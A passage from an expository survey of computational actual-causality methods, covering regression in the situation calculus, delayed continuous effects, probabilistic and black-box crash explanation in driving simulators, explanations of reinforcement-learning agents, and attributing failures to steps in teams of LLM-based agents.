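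The two notions are useful when a log records an action but not its outcome, which is common. Suppose the parcel robot's key sometimes jams, and the log lists the robot's attempt to unlock the door but not whether the lock moved. If the key worked, the causes are the key, the unlocking and the delivery, as before. If it jammed, the causes are the remote signal and the delivery. The delivery is therefore a certain cause. The key, the unlocking and the signal are possible causes, and the wave is neither.

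### Avoiding the list of executions

The 2024 method applied these definitions by translating the question into a formula that covered all executions, instead of running the backward search on each one. Each action with two possible reactions doubles the number of executions, so 30 such actions give more than a billion.

The 2025 method uses regression instead. It begins with a rule for deciding whether an action b caused an outcome in a history whose last action is a. There are three ways in which b can be a cause:

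- b is the last action, and it turned the outcome from false to true.
- The outcome was already true before a and stayed true, and b caused it in the history without a.
- a turned the outcome from false to true, and in the history without a, b caused the condition "a is possible, and the outcome would hold after it".

This is the backward search, one action at a time. A second rule handles unknown reactions. Let CAfter([α₁, …, αₙ], φ) mean that φ holds after every execution of the listed actions. Then

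CAfter([α₁, …, αₙ], φ) ≡ CAfter([α₁, …, αₙ₋₁], φ would hold after every possible reaction to αₙ).

An action certainly causes φ if, after every execution, either φ is false or the action caused it. A program can therefore test for certain causes by removing the actions from the end of the list one by one. Each removal adds a single "for every possible reaction" to the formula, rather than a separate branch for each reaction. The final formula refers only to the initial situation. The test for possible causes works the same way, but uses "for some possible reaction".

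Khan and colleagues prove that the final question is equivalent to the original one. They describe the resulting formulas as more compact than those of the 2024 method, but they don't prove a bound on the formulas' length or report running times. Avoiding the list doesn't guarantee a quick answer, because a formula with 30 clauses about "every possible reaction" may be hard to evaluate.

### Effects that arrive late

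By definition, an achievement cause is the action that turned the outcome from false to true. If the outcome is that a room has reached 20 degrees, there may be no such action. For example, somebody turns up the thermostat, and the room warms for half an hour while several irrelevant things happen.

Khan, Mehmood and Zilles extend the definition to such cases, using the power plant from their cooling-failure example. The core temperature changes at a rate that depends on the context. It rises by 35 degrees per second if a pipe has ruptured, by 55 if the cooling system has failed, and by 100 if both have. Otherwise it stays constant. Only one of these contexts can hold at a time, and only actions can switch between them.

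| Time | Event | Temperature at that moment | Change per second afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | The pipe ruptures | −50 | +35 |
| 15 s | The cooling system fails | 300 | +100 |
| 20 s | Somebody measures the radiation | 800 | +100 |
| 26 s | Somebody repairs the pipe | 1,400 | +55 |

The outcome to explain is that the core has reached 1,000 degrees, which happened at 22 seconds. The last event before that was the measurement, which did nothing to the temperature. The definition finds the primary cause in three steps:

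1. Find the interval between two events in which the outcome came about for good. Here it runs from 20 to 26 seconds.
2. Find the context that held during that interval. Here it is "ruptured and cooling failed".
3. Find the action that brought about that context, using the ordinary definition of a primary cause. Here it is the cooling failure at 15 seconds.

Khan and colleagues prove that an outcome has at most one primary cause. It may have none if the context that produced it had held from the start. The definition does not yet cover indirect causes or outcomes that combine several conditions. This gap matters in the example because the rupture also made a difference. Without it, the core would have reached only 555 degrees by 26 seconds.

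The definition can also identify an event as the primary cause when it did very little. Suppose the cooling system fails at 34 seconds instead of 15. The core is already at 965 degrees by then, and the next event is a measurement at 40 seconds. The cooling failure is still the primary cause, although without it the rupture would have brought the core to 1,000 degrees less than a second later.

### A but-for test that removes the rivals

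In this last history, the rupture is a preempted rival that came before the cause. That cannot happen when effects are immediate, because the earlier event would have achieved the outcome itself. With continuous change, an earlier event can take time to produce the outcome, and a later event can produce it first. A but-for test therefore has to account for rivals both before and after the cause.

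Khan and colleagues' modified test works as follows:

1. Replace the primary cause with an action that does nothing, at the same time.
2. Check whether the outcome has a primary cause in the new history. If so, that action was a preempted rival, so replace it too.
3. Repeat until the outcome has no primary cause.

In the history with the late failure, the test replaces the cooling failure and then the rupture, after which the core stays at −50 degrees. In the original history, it only has to replace the cooling failure. The rupture alone brings the core to 685 degrees by 26 seconds.

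Khan and colleagues prove that, after these replacements, either the outcome no longer holds or the history becomes impossible to carry out. The theorem requires that none of the contexts held at the start, because if the pipe had already been broken, the core could overheat without any action to remove. The outcome must also be a condition on a single continuous quantity, such as a temperature above a threshold, and the history must be a single sequence of actions.

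The theorem supports the definition only weakly. The procedure removes causes until none is left, and if no context held at the start, the outcome cannot come about without a cause. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem would also hold if the cause were defined as the last action that does something. The test resembles removing both the robot's unlocking and the remote signal, which could not distinguish the key from its backup. Here the definition has already identified the cause before the removals begin, so the test can only check it.

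### Causes that raise the probability of failure

The definitions of certain and possible causes do not use probabilities, so a one-in-a-million reaction counts as possible just as a likely one does. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn's probabilistic version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. Roughly, a cause and its effect must both be able to occur, and the effect must be less probable in alternative scenarios that lack the cause but keep a chosen set of other facts the same.

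The program takes two inputs. The first is a Markov chain without loops, which is a set of states with the probability of moving from each state to the next. The second is a condition that describes the effect, usually a failure. The program returns a condition that describes the cause.

In the running example, a car in a valley tries to reach a flag on a hill. From its starting state, it moves to either a slower state further back or a faster state further on, each with probability 0.5. The probability of passing through the slower state and then failing is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.345. The probability of failing without passing through it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Since 0.345 is greater, the slower state is a cause of failure.

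This comparison can miss rare causes. Suppose the car reached some third state only once in a hundred runs but always failed from there. The probability of failing through that state would be 0.01, well below 0.15, so the state would not count as a cause. The program also takes no history as input. It would return the slower state even for a run in which the car failed after passing through the faster one, although the slower state did not cause that failure. The result is closer to a general claim about the model than to a claim about the actual cause of one failure.

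The basic algorithm uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. The constraints describe the Markov chain, the effect and the definition of a cause, and the solver fills in the cause as an unknown. Because this becomes slow for large chains, Rafieioskouei and colleagues add a faster method:

1. Group states that give the same answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car has passed a certain position.
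2. Calculate a range for each probability, since states in the same group may behave differently.
3. Look for a cause whose lowest probability of leading to the effect is above the highest probability of the effect without it. Any cause that passes this strict test is also a cause in the original chain.
4. If there is none, split a group and try again. One version splits the group with the most distinct sets of transition probabilities, and another splits the group with the widest range for the probability of the effect.

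For the car, the initial grouping puts the slower state with others. The group fails because its lowest probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is below 0.15. After one split, the slower state is in its own group and passes with 0.345.

The tests used the car, a simulated lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot simulator that had to reach either a target speed or a target altitude. The table gives times for the largest chain in each test, averaged over ten runs.

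| Test | States | Solver alone | Faster of the two grouping versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 27,547 | 18.4 s | 1.2 s |
| Lunar lander | 47,915 | 39.2 s | 9.9 s |
| F-16, target speed | 13,842 | 9,582 s | 396 s |
| F-16, target altitude | 6,535 | 7,464 s | 320 s |

The number of states predicts running time poorly. The F-16 chains are deep with little branching, which makes them much harder than the lander's chains, which are shallow and branch more. On some small chains, grouping took more time than it saved. The simulators were deterministic, so Rafieioskouei and colleagues added noise with randomly chosen probabilities. The tests are therefore good evidence about speed but weak evidence about what makes real aircraft fail.

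One F-16 result shows how much interpretation the program's output still needs. The aircraft had to climb from 1,000 to 1,400 feet, and the program returned a state from which failure was certain, described by five readings, including an altitude of 1,293 feet. Rafieioskouei and colleagues explain that the aircraft had climbed so fast that the autopilot corrected sharply and exceeded the G-force limit. But the aircraft succeeded from an alternative state at 1,349 feet, so the height gained cannot be the whole explanation.

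### The cost of checking one cause

Even without probabilities, checking a cause can be hard. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, it involves two searches. Condition AC2 requires that the outcome would not occur under some alternative value of the cause, with some set of facts held fixed. This is an NP question, meaning that a program can quickly verify a proposed solution but may have to search a long time for one. AC3 requires that no smaller part of the cause satisfies AC2. This is the reverse kind of question, because finding one such part proves the answer is no.

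The class D₁ᴾ contains problems that combine one question of each kind. Woydt and colleagues report that checking a candidate under the modified definition is D₁ᴾ-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in that class. Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, it is generally Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Problems in Σ₂ᴾ have the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?", and computer scientists generally believe that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder than D₁ᴾ-complete ones. Checking a cause under the original definition takes this form because the definition's extra condition must hold for every subset of the held variables. Halpern's simplification therefore also made causes easier to check.

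In the full situation calculus, an action theory may leave the initial situation partly unspecified, including how many objects there are. Deciding whether a fact held at some point in a history can then require proving an arbitrary theorem of first-order logic. This is undecidable, so no program can answer every such question. Regression removes the actions from the question, but the remaining question about the initial situation can still be undecidable.

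Liu and Belle therefore state how much computation their test needs if it can use an oracle, an imaginary device that answers such questions in one step. The test is then manageable because a history of n actions has only n opening stretches, and replaying the rest of the history after each one takes at most n steps.

Most planners avoid the problem because they start from a complete description of a finite world. The backward search then takes little computation too. At each point in the history, a program can check the current condition by simulating the causes found so far to see whether they still lead to the outcome. The number of simulated steps grows roughly with the square of the history's length. Unlike the Halpern–Pearl test, the search doesn't have to try different sets of facts to hold fixed. Khan and Soutchanski's prototype, written in the logic programming language Prolog, took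 less than 0.02 seconds on an example with about 20 blocks.

### Listing every actual cause

Any set of variables in a causal model could be a candidate cause, so finding all the causes takes more than checking one candidate. Calculating measures such as the degree of blame requires the complete list. Earlier exact methods returned a single smallest cause and worked only with true-or-false variables. Woydt and colleagues' algorithm, TrAC (for "tracing actual causes"), finds all the causes under the modified definition.

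Its main idea is to start from the outcome that did not happen and work backwards. For Suzy and Billy, that outcome is an intact bottle. The steps are:

1. **Find what the opposite outcome requires.** Going backwards through the equations, the algorithm collects every combination of values compatible with an intact bottle. In all of them, neither rock hits.
2. **List the sets of variables worth testing.** Starting from the bottle, the algorithm repeatedly keeps a variable or replaces it with the variables that directly affect it, and may drop some along the way. This produces sets such as "Suzy's hit and Billy's hit" and "Suzy's throw and Billy's hit".
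3. **Test each set.** The algorithm disconnects the variables in the set from their equations and updates the combinations from step 1. It then divides the set in every possible way into a candidate cause and facts to hold fixed. A candidate passes if one of the combinations has the actual context and the actual values of the held facts.
4. **Keep the smallest causes.** The algorithm deletes any candidate that contains a smaller one.

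For the set "Suzy's throw and Billy's hit", the algorithm can treat the throw as the candidate and hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. In a matching combination, Suzy doesn't throw and the bottle is intact, so her throw passes. Her rock's hit passes in the same way. The two throws also pass as a pair, but step 4 deletes the pair because it contains Suzy's throw. The final list contains only her throw and her rock's hit, each with degree of responsibility 1/2.

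The lookup in step 3 replaces a search through all the candidate's alternative values. Step 2 is safe because a variable can be dropped if it affects the outcome only through other variables in the set, whose values the intervention has already fixed. Once all such variables are dropped, each remaining variable has a path to the outcome that avoids the others, and Woydt and colleagues prove that step 2 generates every set with this property.

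The number of lookups can still reach 3ᵃ, where a is the number of variables that can affect the outcome. With 14 such variables, that is almost 4.8 million. The algorithm can skip most sets, because one quick check often rules out every division of a set. In random models with at least ten variables, it skipped over 97% of the sets on average when the variables had many connections, and 73–94% when they had few.

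Woydt and colleagues ran TrAC on 390 random models with 3 to 15 true-or-false variables, and it finished on every one. With 15 variables, the average time was 0.3 seconds for the most sparsely connected models, 18 seconds for the middle group and 773 seconds for the densest. The slowest run took about 1,600 seconds. TrAC was typically more than ten times as fast as a brute-force method. Methods that look for only one cause were faster than TrAC but solve an easier problem.

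Memory sets a firmer limit than time. With 16 variables, TrAC ran out of memory on a machine with 32 GB. Each extra true-or-false variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so doubling the memory makes room for only about one more variable.

This limit is tight for action histories. A causal model of the parcel history has 20 variables if it includes one for each of the five events and one for each of the three fluents after every event. TrAC could handle the smaller parcel models, where somebody has chosen the important variables in advance. For the full history, the backward search takes much less computation, if someone has written down the action theory.

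## Explaining failures of a system that can only be run, not read

The backward search works because an action theory specifies what each action needs and what it changes. Nobody has written such rules for a neural network that steers a car. The network turns each sensor reading into a steering command through a huge number of learned parameters, and the manufacturer may keep even those secret. But an engineer can usually run the network in a simulator, change something on the road and see whether the car still crashes.

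Elimelech and colleagues' causal test uses a simulator, a list of things in the surroundings that one can change, and a check that classifies each run as a success or a particular type of failure. The simulator takes a description of the surroundings and returns the path that the system followed. The controller remains a black box, so one can observe its inputs and outputs but not how it works. In their example, a simulated car has to reach the end of a track without hitting any of the round obstacles on it.

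### A causal model with two layers

The first layer of the causal model has a variable for each obstacle, equal to 1 if the obstacle is where it was during the crash and 0 if it has been removed. The second layer is a single variable, equal to 1 if the run ends in the same failure as the original. No formula connects the layers, so one has to run the simulator to find the value of the second.

Elimelech and colleagues make three decisions that suit this model to a moving machine:

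- **The shape of the track stays fixed.** One cannot remove it as one removes an obstacle, and a crash on a different track would arguably be a different event. An explanation can therefore never cite a sharp bend.
- **Only obstacles that the car's sensor picked up can be part of an explanation.** The car may have crashed long before it reached the others.
- **"The same failure" means a crash into the same obstacle.** If any crash counted, the search could return obstacles that explain a different accident. If only an identical path counted, the slightest change would produce a new outcome, which is the problem Lewis saw in defining events too finely.

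The model leaves out everything that happens between the obstacles and the crash, such as when the car detected each obstacle and which way it swerved. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that adding variables for successive moments would make the model more accurate but explanations much harder to compute.

This omission matters for preemption. In a two-layer model of the parcel delivery, the key and the remote signal would be a joint cause, as they were in the key-or-remote model. A simulator could easily record that the door was already unlocked when the signal arrived, but the model would have no variable for that fact.

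### Reproducing a crash

In a June 2026 study, Elimelech and colleagues look for sufficient explanations. A set of obstacles is a sufficient explanation if the same crash happens with only those obstacles on the track, and no smaller part of the set produces it. Each obstacle is then a necessary element of a sufficient set, much as in the NESS test. However, the set only has to be sufficient on an otherwise empty track. With other obstacles present, the car might take a different line and avoid the crash.

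An exhaustive search tries every combination of observed obstacles, and each combination needs a simulation run. A faster algorithm uses an approximate degree of responsibility to decide what to try first:

1. Remove random groups of obstacles from the original scene, and run the simulator after each removal.
2. Keep the groups whose removal changed the failure, and discard any that contains a smaller such group.
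3. Give each obstacle a score of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest remaining group that includes it. An obstacle in no group scores 0.
4. Start with an empty track and add obstacles, highest score first, until the original crash happens again.
5. If a minimal explanation is needed, trim the set by testing all its subsets.

The scores affect only the order of the search. The simulator checks the final set, so bad scores waste runs but cannot produce a set that fails to reproduce the crash.

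The tests used 32 crashes in LiteRacer, an open-source driving simulator, with its standard neural-network controller. The table shows median results when the algorithm used 200 runs to estimate the scores.

| Obstacles | Size of the smallest explanation | Runs, exhaustive search | Runs, guided search | Runs, guided search with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 205 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 206 | 342 |
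| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 207 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 207 | 399 |

With trimming, the guided search always found an explanation as small as the one the exhaustive search found. Without trimming, the median explanation contained between 5 and 7.5 obstacles, most of them unnecessary. The guided search with trimming needed fewer runs than the exhaustive search only in the scenes with 12 or 15 obstacles, and only when the scores were reasonably good. When the scores were estimated from 100 runs, it took 1,261 runs for 15 obstacles, more than the exhaustive search, because the sets were larger before trimming and so had more subsets to test.

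### Avoiding a crash

An engineer can know how to reproduce a crash without knowing how to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, but so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 leaves the second set in place, so the car still hits obstacle 6. Removing both obstacles 1 and 3 prevents the crash, although those two could not have caused it by themselves.

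This October study calls obstacles 1 and 3 a necessary explanation, meaning a minimal set whose removal changes the outcome. In a two-layer model, such a set is an actual cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. The only other facts one could hold fixed are the remaining obstacles, which stay in place anyway, so the definition reduces to a but-for test on groups of obstacles.

Removing the causes named in a necessary explanation does not guarantee a repair. The test counts the outcome as changed if the car no longer fails in the same way, so a removal passes even if the car then hits a different obstacle. An engineer who wants the car to finish the course should count every crash as the same failure.

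Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the crash into it, but that is as uninformative as saying that the parcel was delivered because the robot delivered it, so Yaacov and colleagues keep the obstacle that the car hit in place in their tests. Their search is otherwise similar to the one from June, but it starts from the original scene and removes obstacles, highest score first, until the failure changes.

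They tested it in LiteRacer and in MetaDrive, a more realistic driving simulator. The tests covered 15 types of track, with 100 crashes on each and 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. The baseline was an exhaustive search that tried the smallest sets first and stopped as soon as one worked. The guided search needed fewer runs for all 75 combinations of track type and number of obstacles, even counting the 50 runs it used for the scores. The average fell from 447 runs to 97 on one long, narrow LiteRacer track, but only from 340 to 324 on a curved MetaDrive track.

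Yaacov and colleagues then used necessary explanations to find a similar scene without the original crash. Their program used a third of its 400 simulation runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to try moving only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared it with random changes to the scene and with DeCaF, an existing method that learns from successful and failed runs to predict which changes will help.

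In LiteRacer, the causal method and random changes both always found a scene without the original crash, but the causal method made smaller changes. Its scenes were closer to the original than DeCaF's in 74 of the 75 combinations. On one short, narrow track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.42 for the causal method, 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random changes. In MetaDrive, no method always succeeded, but the causal method had the highest success rate.

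Removing an obstacle is a cruder change than necessary if moving it slightly would have prevented the failure. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, therefore replace each on-or-off variable with the obstacle's coordinates. A cause is then a set of coordinates that could be changed to avoid the failure, provided that no part of the set could avoid it with a smaller total change. The responsibility score accounts for the size of the change, and it guided the search better than the on-or-off score in two driving simulators. The paper also uses scores based on removals to search for sufficient explanations, although these scores seem to suit necessary ones better. It does so because crashes are rare in random simulations, which makes it easier to collect examples of removals that prevent a crash than of small sets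 that produce one.

### Learning which objects mattered

All these searches need a new simulation for every change. In *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) try to learn causes from recorded data instead. They work in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error, guided by rewards. They want to identify which objects influenced what happened at a given moment.

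In the main example, a pusher at position 49 moves two units right and pushes a block from position 50 to 52. An obstacle stands behind the pusher at position 20. The obstacle's position passes the but-for test, because the block would not have reached 52 if the obstacle had been directly in front of it. The same is true of every other object in the room that could have been in the way.

A functional actual cause must meet a stricter standard. The definition divides all possible states into regions within which the outcome depends only on certain variables. The block's final position depends only on the pusher when the obstacle is out of the way, but on both the pusher and the obstacle in the much smaller region where the obstacle is just ahead of the block. X = x is a functional actual cause if it meets the first two conditions of the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and the actual state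 lies in the region where the outcome depends only on X.

Putting every state in a single region that depends on every variable would trivially satisfy this extra condition, so the division has to minimise Σ|Iₖ||bₖ|, where |Iₖ| is the number of states in region k and |bₖ| is the number of variables that matter there. This puts as many states as possible into regions with few causes. An obstacle that stops the block is then a cause, while the distant obstacle is not. Halpern and Hitchcock's approach needs somebody to rank possible worlds by how normal they are, whereas this definition uses the structure of the environment for a similar purpose.

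Chuck and colleagues find the regions by training two neural networks together. One selects variables from a state, and the other predicts the outcome from those variables alone. Training penalises both wrong predictions and the number of variables selected. This method, called JACI, had an error rate of 13% in a block-pushing game, compared with 22% to 41% for three simpler methods. In a small version of the video game Breakout, the error rates were 3.6% for JACI and 10% to 35% for the others. The correct answers came from the simulator's record of which objects interacted, so the tests do not establish how JACI handles preemption. Without careful tuning, JACI can also classify everything or nothing as a cause.

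Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler test. An object interacts with a target if the target's next state would have had a different probability without the object:

p(next state of target | actual state) ≠ p(next state of target | same state without the object)

A learned model of the environment estimates both probabilities. For a robot in a simulated kitchen, the new method was wrong in 7.2% of cases and JACI in 19.7%. For a robot arm pushing a block, the difference was small, at 5.1% and 6.2%. Since this is a but-for test on objects, it should miss causes that act together when either would be enough, such as two wedges holding a door shut.

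A program can link these interactions over successive moments into a path from the agent's action to the target, rather like a causal chain. Chuck and colleagues use the paths only for training. Their agent learns from a failed attempt if its actions affected the object it was supposed to move, and ignores the attempt otherwise. This restriction made learning up to four times as efficient. The same paths could also help explain how an agent moved an object when nobody has written an action theory.

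### Explaining a game-playing agent

Before any of this work, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, used causal models to explain why learned agents act as they do. In their models, each arrow between two variables is labelled with the action that makes one affect the other. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, building a supply depot affects the number of depots, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. People draw the arrows, and a program estimates the equations from the agent's experience during training.

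To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward and reports the first and last links. To explain why the agent did not do something else, the program compares this chain with the one for the alternative. If a user asks why the agent did not build barracks, the answer is that more supply depots were more desirable, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The agent had one depot then, and the model estimated that three would be best.

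Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched the agent play, then predicted its next action in eight new clips. They got two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| A variable that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
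| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal explanations were significantly better than the last two conditions, but the detailed ones were not. People who only watched the game scored barely above 8, which is what someone would have scored by answering "I don't know" every time. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

The main practical limit was that somebody had to draw the arrows in the causal model. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, removed this limit by learning them from data. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, also learn the arrows, but between quantities that experts choose, such as the number of units of each type in a strategy game. In a study with eight experienced players, all eight predictions made with the causal models were correct, compared with four of eight when the players instead had scores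 for how much each feature mattered and could look back at earlier states. The study was exploratory and too small to establish the size of the benefit.

### Simulators and unfamiliar situations

The driving studies explain crashes that happened in the simulator, so they don't test whether the simulator matches a real road. To explain a real crash, an engineer would first have to reconstruct the scene in the simulator. If low sun had blinded the car's camera and the simulator did not model glare, searching over obstacles could not reveal the cause.

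Both studies also assume that the same scene always leads to the same run. With any randomness, a crash could disappear by chance after a removal. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) addresses cases where outcomes are random and the exact causal model is unknown. It searches for a minimal change to the agent's actions that would improve the expected outcome under every model consistent with what is known. This is safer than relying on one simulator, but it explains average outcomes rather than a single run.

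Another danger is that an intervention creates a situation the policy never met in training. A car that has trained with many arrangements of obstacles has probably encountered something like a nearly empty track. But if we delete the table from under the object a robot is handling, the robot's reaction may have more to do with the unfamiliar scene than with the original failure. Learned models of the environment have a similar weakness. Chuck and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that their model may give the actual outcome a low probability because the altered state is unlike its training data, and the test would then falsely detect an interaction. They reduce this risk by repeatedly retraining the model on altered states.

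Small interventions are less likely to cause this problem. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add small random shifts to a policy's actions and learn which features of a run most affect the total reward. They found that one policy for swinging up a pendulum worked better clockwise than anticlockwise, even though the task is symmetrical. They also found that a simulated table-tennis robot did badly when it swung its arm forward too early. These findings could help an engineer improve the policy, but they describe patterns across many runs and don't explain why the robot missed a particular ball.

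### Causes outside the list, and inside the controller

A search can find only the causes on its list of candidates. The driving studies list obstacles, so their searches cannot attribute a crash to the driving. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, list the controller's responses instead. They divide the possible inputs and outputs into small cells, and each range of inputs becomes a variable whose value is the controller's response. Their program then searches for responses that, if changed, would have avoided the failure. If it finds some, it has also found a repair for that run. If it finds none, one can be fairly confident that the controller was not to blame.

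One search might therefore trace a crash to obstacles 1 and 3, while the other traces the same crash to the controller's tendency to steer left when an obstacle is close on the right. Both explanations could be correct, as when an engineer and a psychologist give different causes for a traffic accident. Which one someone needs depends on whether they can move the obstacles or retrain the controller.

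Even Lu and colleagues' method cannot explain why the controller steers left on that reading. It would give the same explanation for two networks with the same responses, even if one had detected the obstacle and the other had reacted to its shadow. The explanations of game-playing agents have a similar gap. Madumal and colleagues' equations describe what building a depot does in the game, and the answer about barracks assumes that the agent built the depot for that effect. The answer would be the same for an agent that had merely picked up a habit of building depots early in training. Zhang and colleagues state that their causal graphs are meant to match the policy's behaviour, not to recover its internal reasoning.

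## Finding the agent or step that made a team of agents fail

Changing one agent's action in a team can change what all the others do next, whereas removing one obstacle from a track does not make the other obstacles move. A causal test for teams therefore needs a rule for how the other agents would have reacted.

### How the other agents react

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give such a rule for teams in which each agent observes only part of the situation. An agent's information state is whatever it bases its decisions on, such as its observations and actions so far. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each information state. To reason about a single run, they separate chance from everything else:

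action = g(information state, noise)

The function g is fixed, and the noise represents chance at that moment. Equations of the same kind describe the agents' observations and the changes in the world.

An intervention replaces one agent's equation at one moment with a chosen action and keeps the noise at its values from the actual run. The other agents then follow their policies in response to what they now observe, so an agent whose information state stays the same does what it did originally. However, different equations can fit the same probabilities but imply different outcomes for the same intervention, so the causes depend partly on which equations the modeller picks.

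The earlier definitions can give odd results when agents react to what has already happened. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and always takes a chance unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, but would otherwise have done so at the second, so the but-for test returns a joint cause of the death: poisoning the water the first time and not poisoning it the second time. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this result by holding fixed that the assassin did nothing at the second chance.

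In another example, holding an action fixed gives the wrong answer. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold fixed that the assassin poisoned the wine, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But if the bodyguard had done that, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead.

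Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a but-for cause, which may contain several actions, and divide those actions into two groups. An action belongs to the actual cause if its agent would have been in the same information state in the counterfactual run. Otherwise it is a background condition. The assassin's inaction at the second chance is a background condition because it depended on the water already being poisoned. The bodyguard is in neither group, since changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim. The definition doesn't fix the problem in Halpern's coffee example, where the antidote still counts as a cause of the survival.

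They also change how the degree of responsibility is calculated. Under the usual formula, an assassin who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, while one who would have tried only once has a degree of 1. An agent could therefore reduce its responsibility by being ready to do more harm. Their version doesn't count an agent's own background conditions, so both assassins have a degree of 1.

They compared the definitions on a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. In six-round games, the agents' team made 12 decisions. In at least half of the runs, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition included in a cause two or more decisions that the new standard treats as background conditions, and the but-for test included three or more. Correcting this and the bodyguard problem changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50–112% at most, depending on the formula. The new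 definition was built to meet this standard, so the experiment shows that the definitions often disagree, but not which is right.

The method requires the policies and the noise to be known, and it searches every alternative. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) reduces the search by sampling, but someone still has to supply a model of the team.

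### The decisive step

Nobody has such a model for a team of agents built on large language models. In a typical team, an orchestrator makes a plan and sends instructions to sub-agents that browse the web or write code. When the team gives a wrong answer, the developer has a long log of messages and wants to know what to fix.

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with a responsible agent and a decisive step. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, explain that a step is a decisive error if replacing the agent's incorrect action with a correct one would have led to success. The label goes to the earliest such step:

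t* = min {t : correcting step t alone turns failure into success}

Several annotators read each log independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not rerun the teams, so the labels are expert judgements about what would have happened.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best methods that use a language model to read the log identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Much stronger models have appeared since that benchmark, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

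The definition applies a but-for test to single steps and picks the earliest one that passes. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps may pass and that picking the earliest follows the benchmark's convention. The earliest step may be a sensible place to start a repair, but later steps that pass the test are but-for causes too. The definition also doesn't cover an agent that should have acted but didn't, because a missing action has no step number.

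### Two errors that each suffice

Suppose a user asks a team of agents for a train's platform and departure time. At step 1, one agent reports the wrong platform. At step 2, another agent, working separately, reports the wrong time. At step 3, a third agent copies both into the answer. The run succeeds only if the platform and the time are both right.

| Steps corrected | Platform | Time | Does the run succeed? |
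|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong | Wrong | No |
| Step 1 | Right | Wrong | No |
| Step 2 | Wrong | Right | No |
| Steps 1 and 2 | Right | Right | Yes |

If we leave the copying alone, no single correction makes the run succeed. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step only for runs where at least one correction works, so this failure has none. An annotator who has to choose will probably mark step 1 because it is the first visible mistake, but that does not make it decisive under the definition.

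The test needs some limit on what counts as a correction, such as the agent doing its own job properly. Without a limit, one could call step 3 decisive because an ideal third agent would have looked up both facts again. The last step of almost any run would then pass the test too, since an agent that knew the right answer could always have given it there.

The tests of actual causation handle this case more easily. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the two errors together form a cause, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The NESS test counts each error as a cause, because either is enough for a wrong answer once the third agent copies it.

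*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for its benchmark, TraceElephant. The decisive step is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and a mistake doesn't count if a later agent has the job of catching it. With no checker in the team, step 1 is decisive, but if the third agent's job were to check both facts, step 3 would be. This rule identifies a decisive step, but fixing only step 1 would still leave the team getting the time wrong.

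Some recent work uses actual causation directly. *CAM* (2026) applies it to the intermediate outputs of agents that write code together. Du and Chen's Audita audits teams of agents that command physical machines. To deal with preemption, it first discards commands whose intended effect never reached the harmful outcome. It then applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the remaining commands, with a separate variable for each required action that nobody took, such as an emergency stop.

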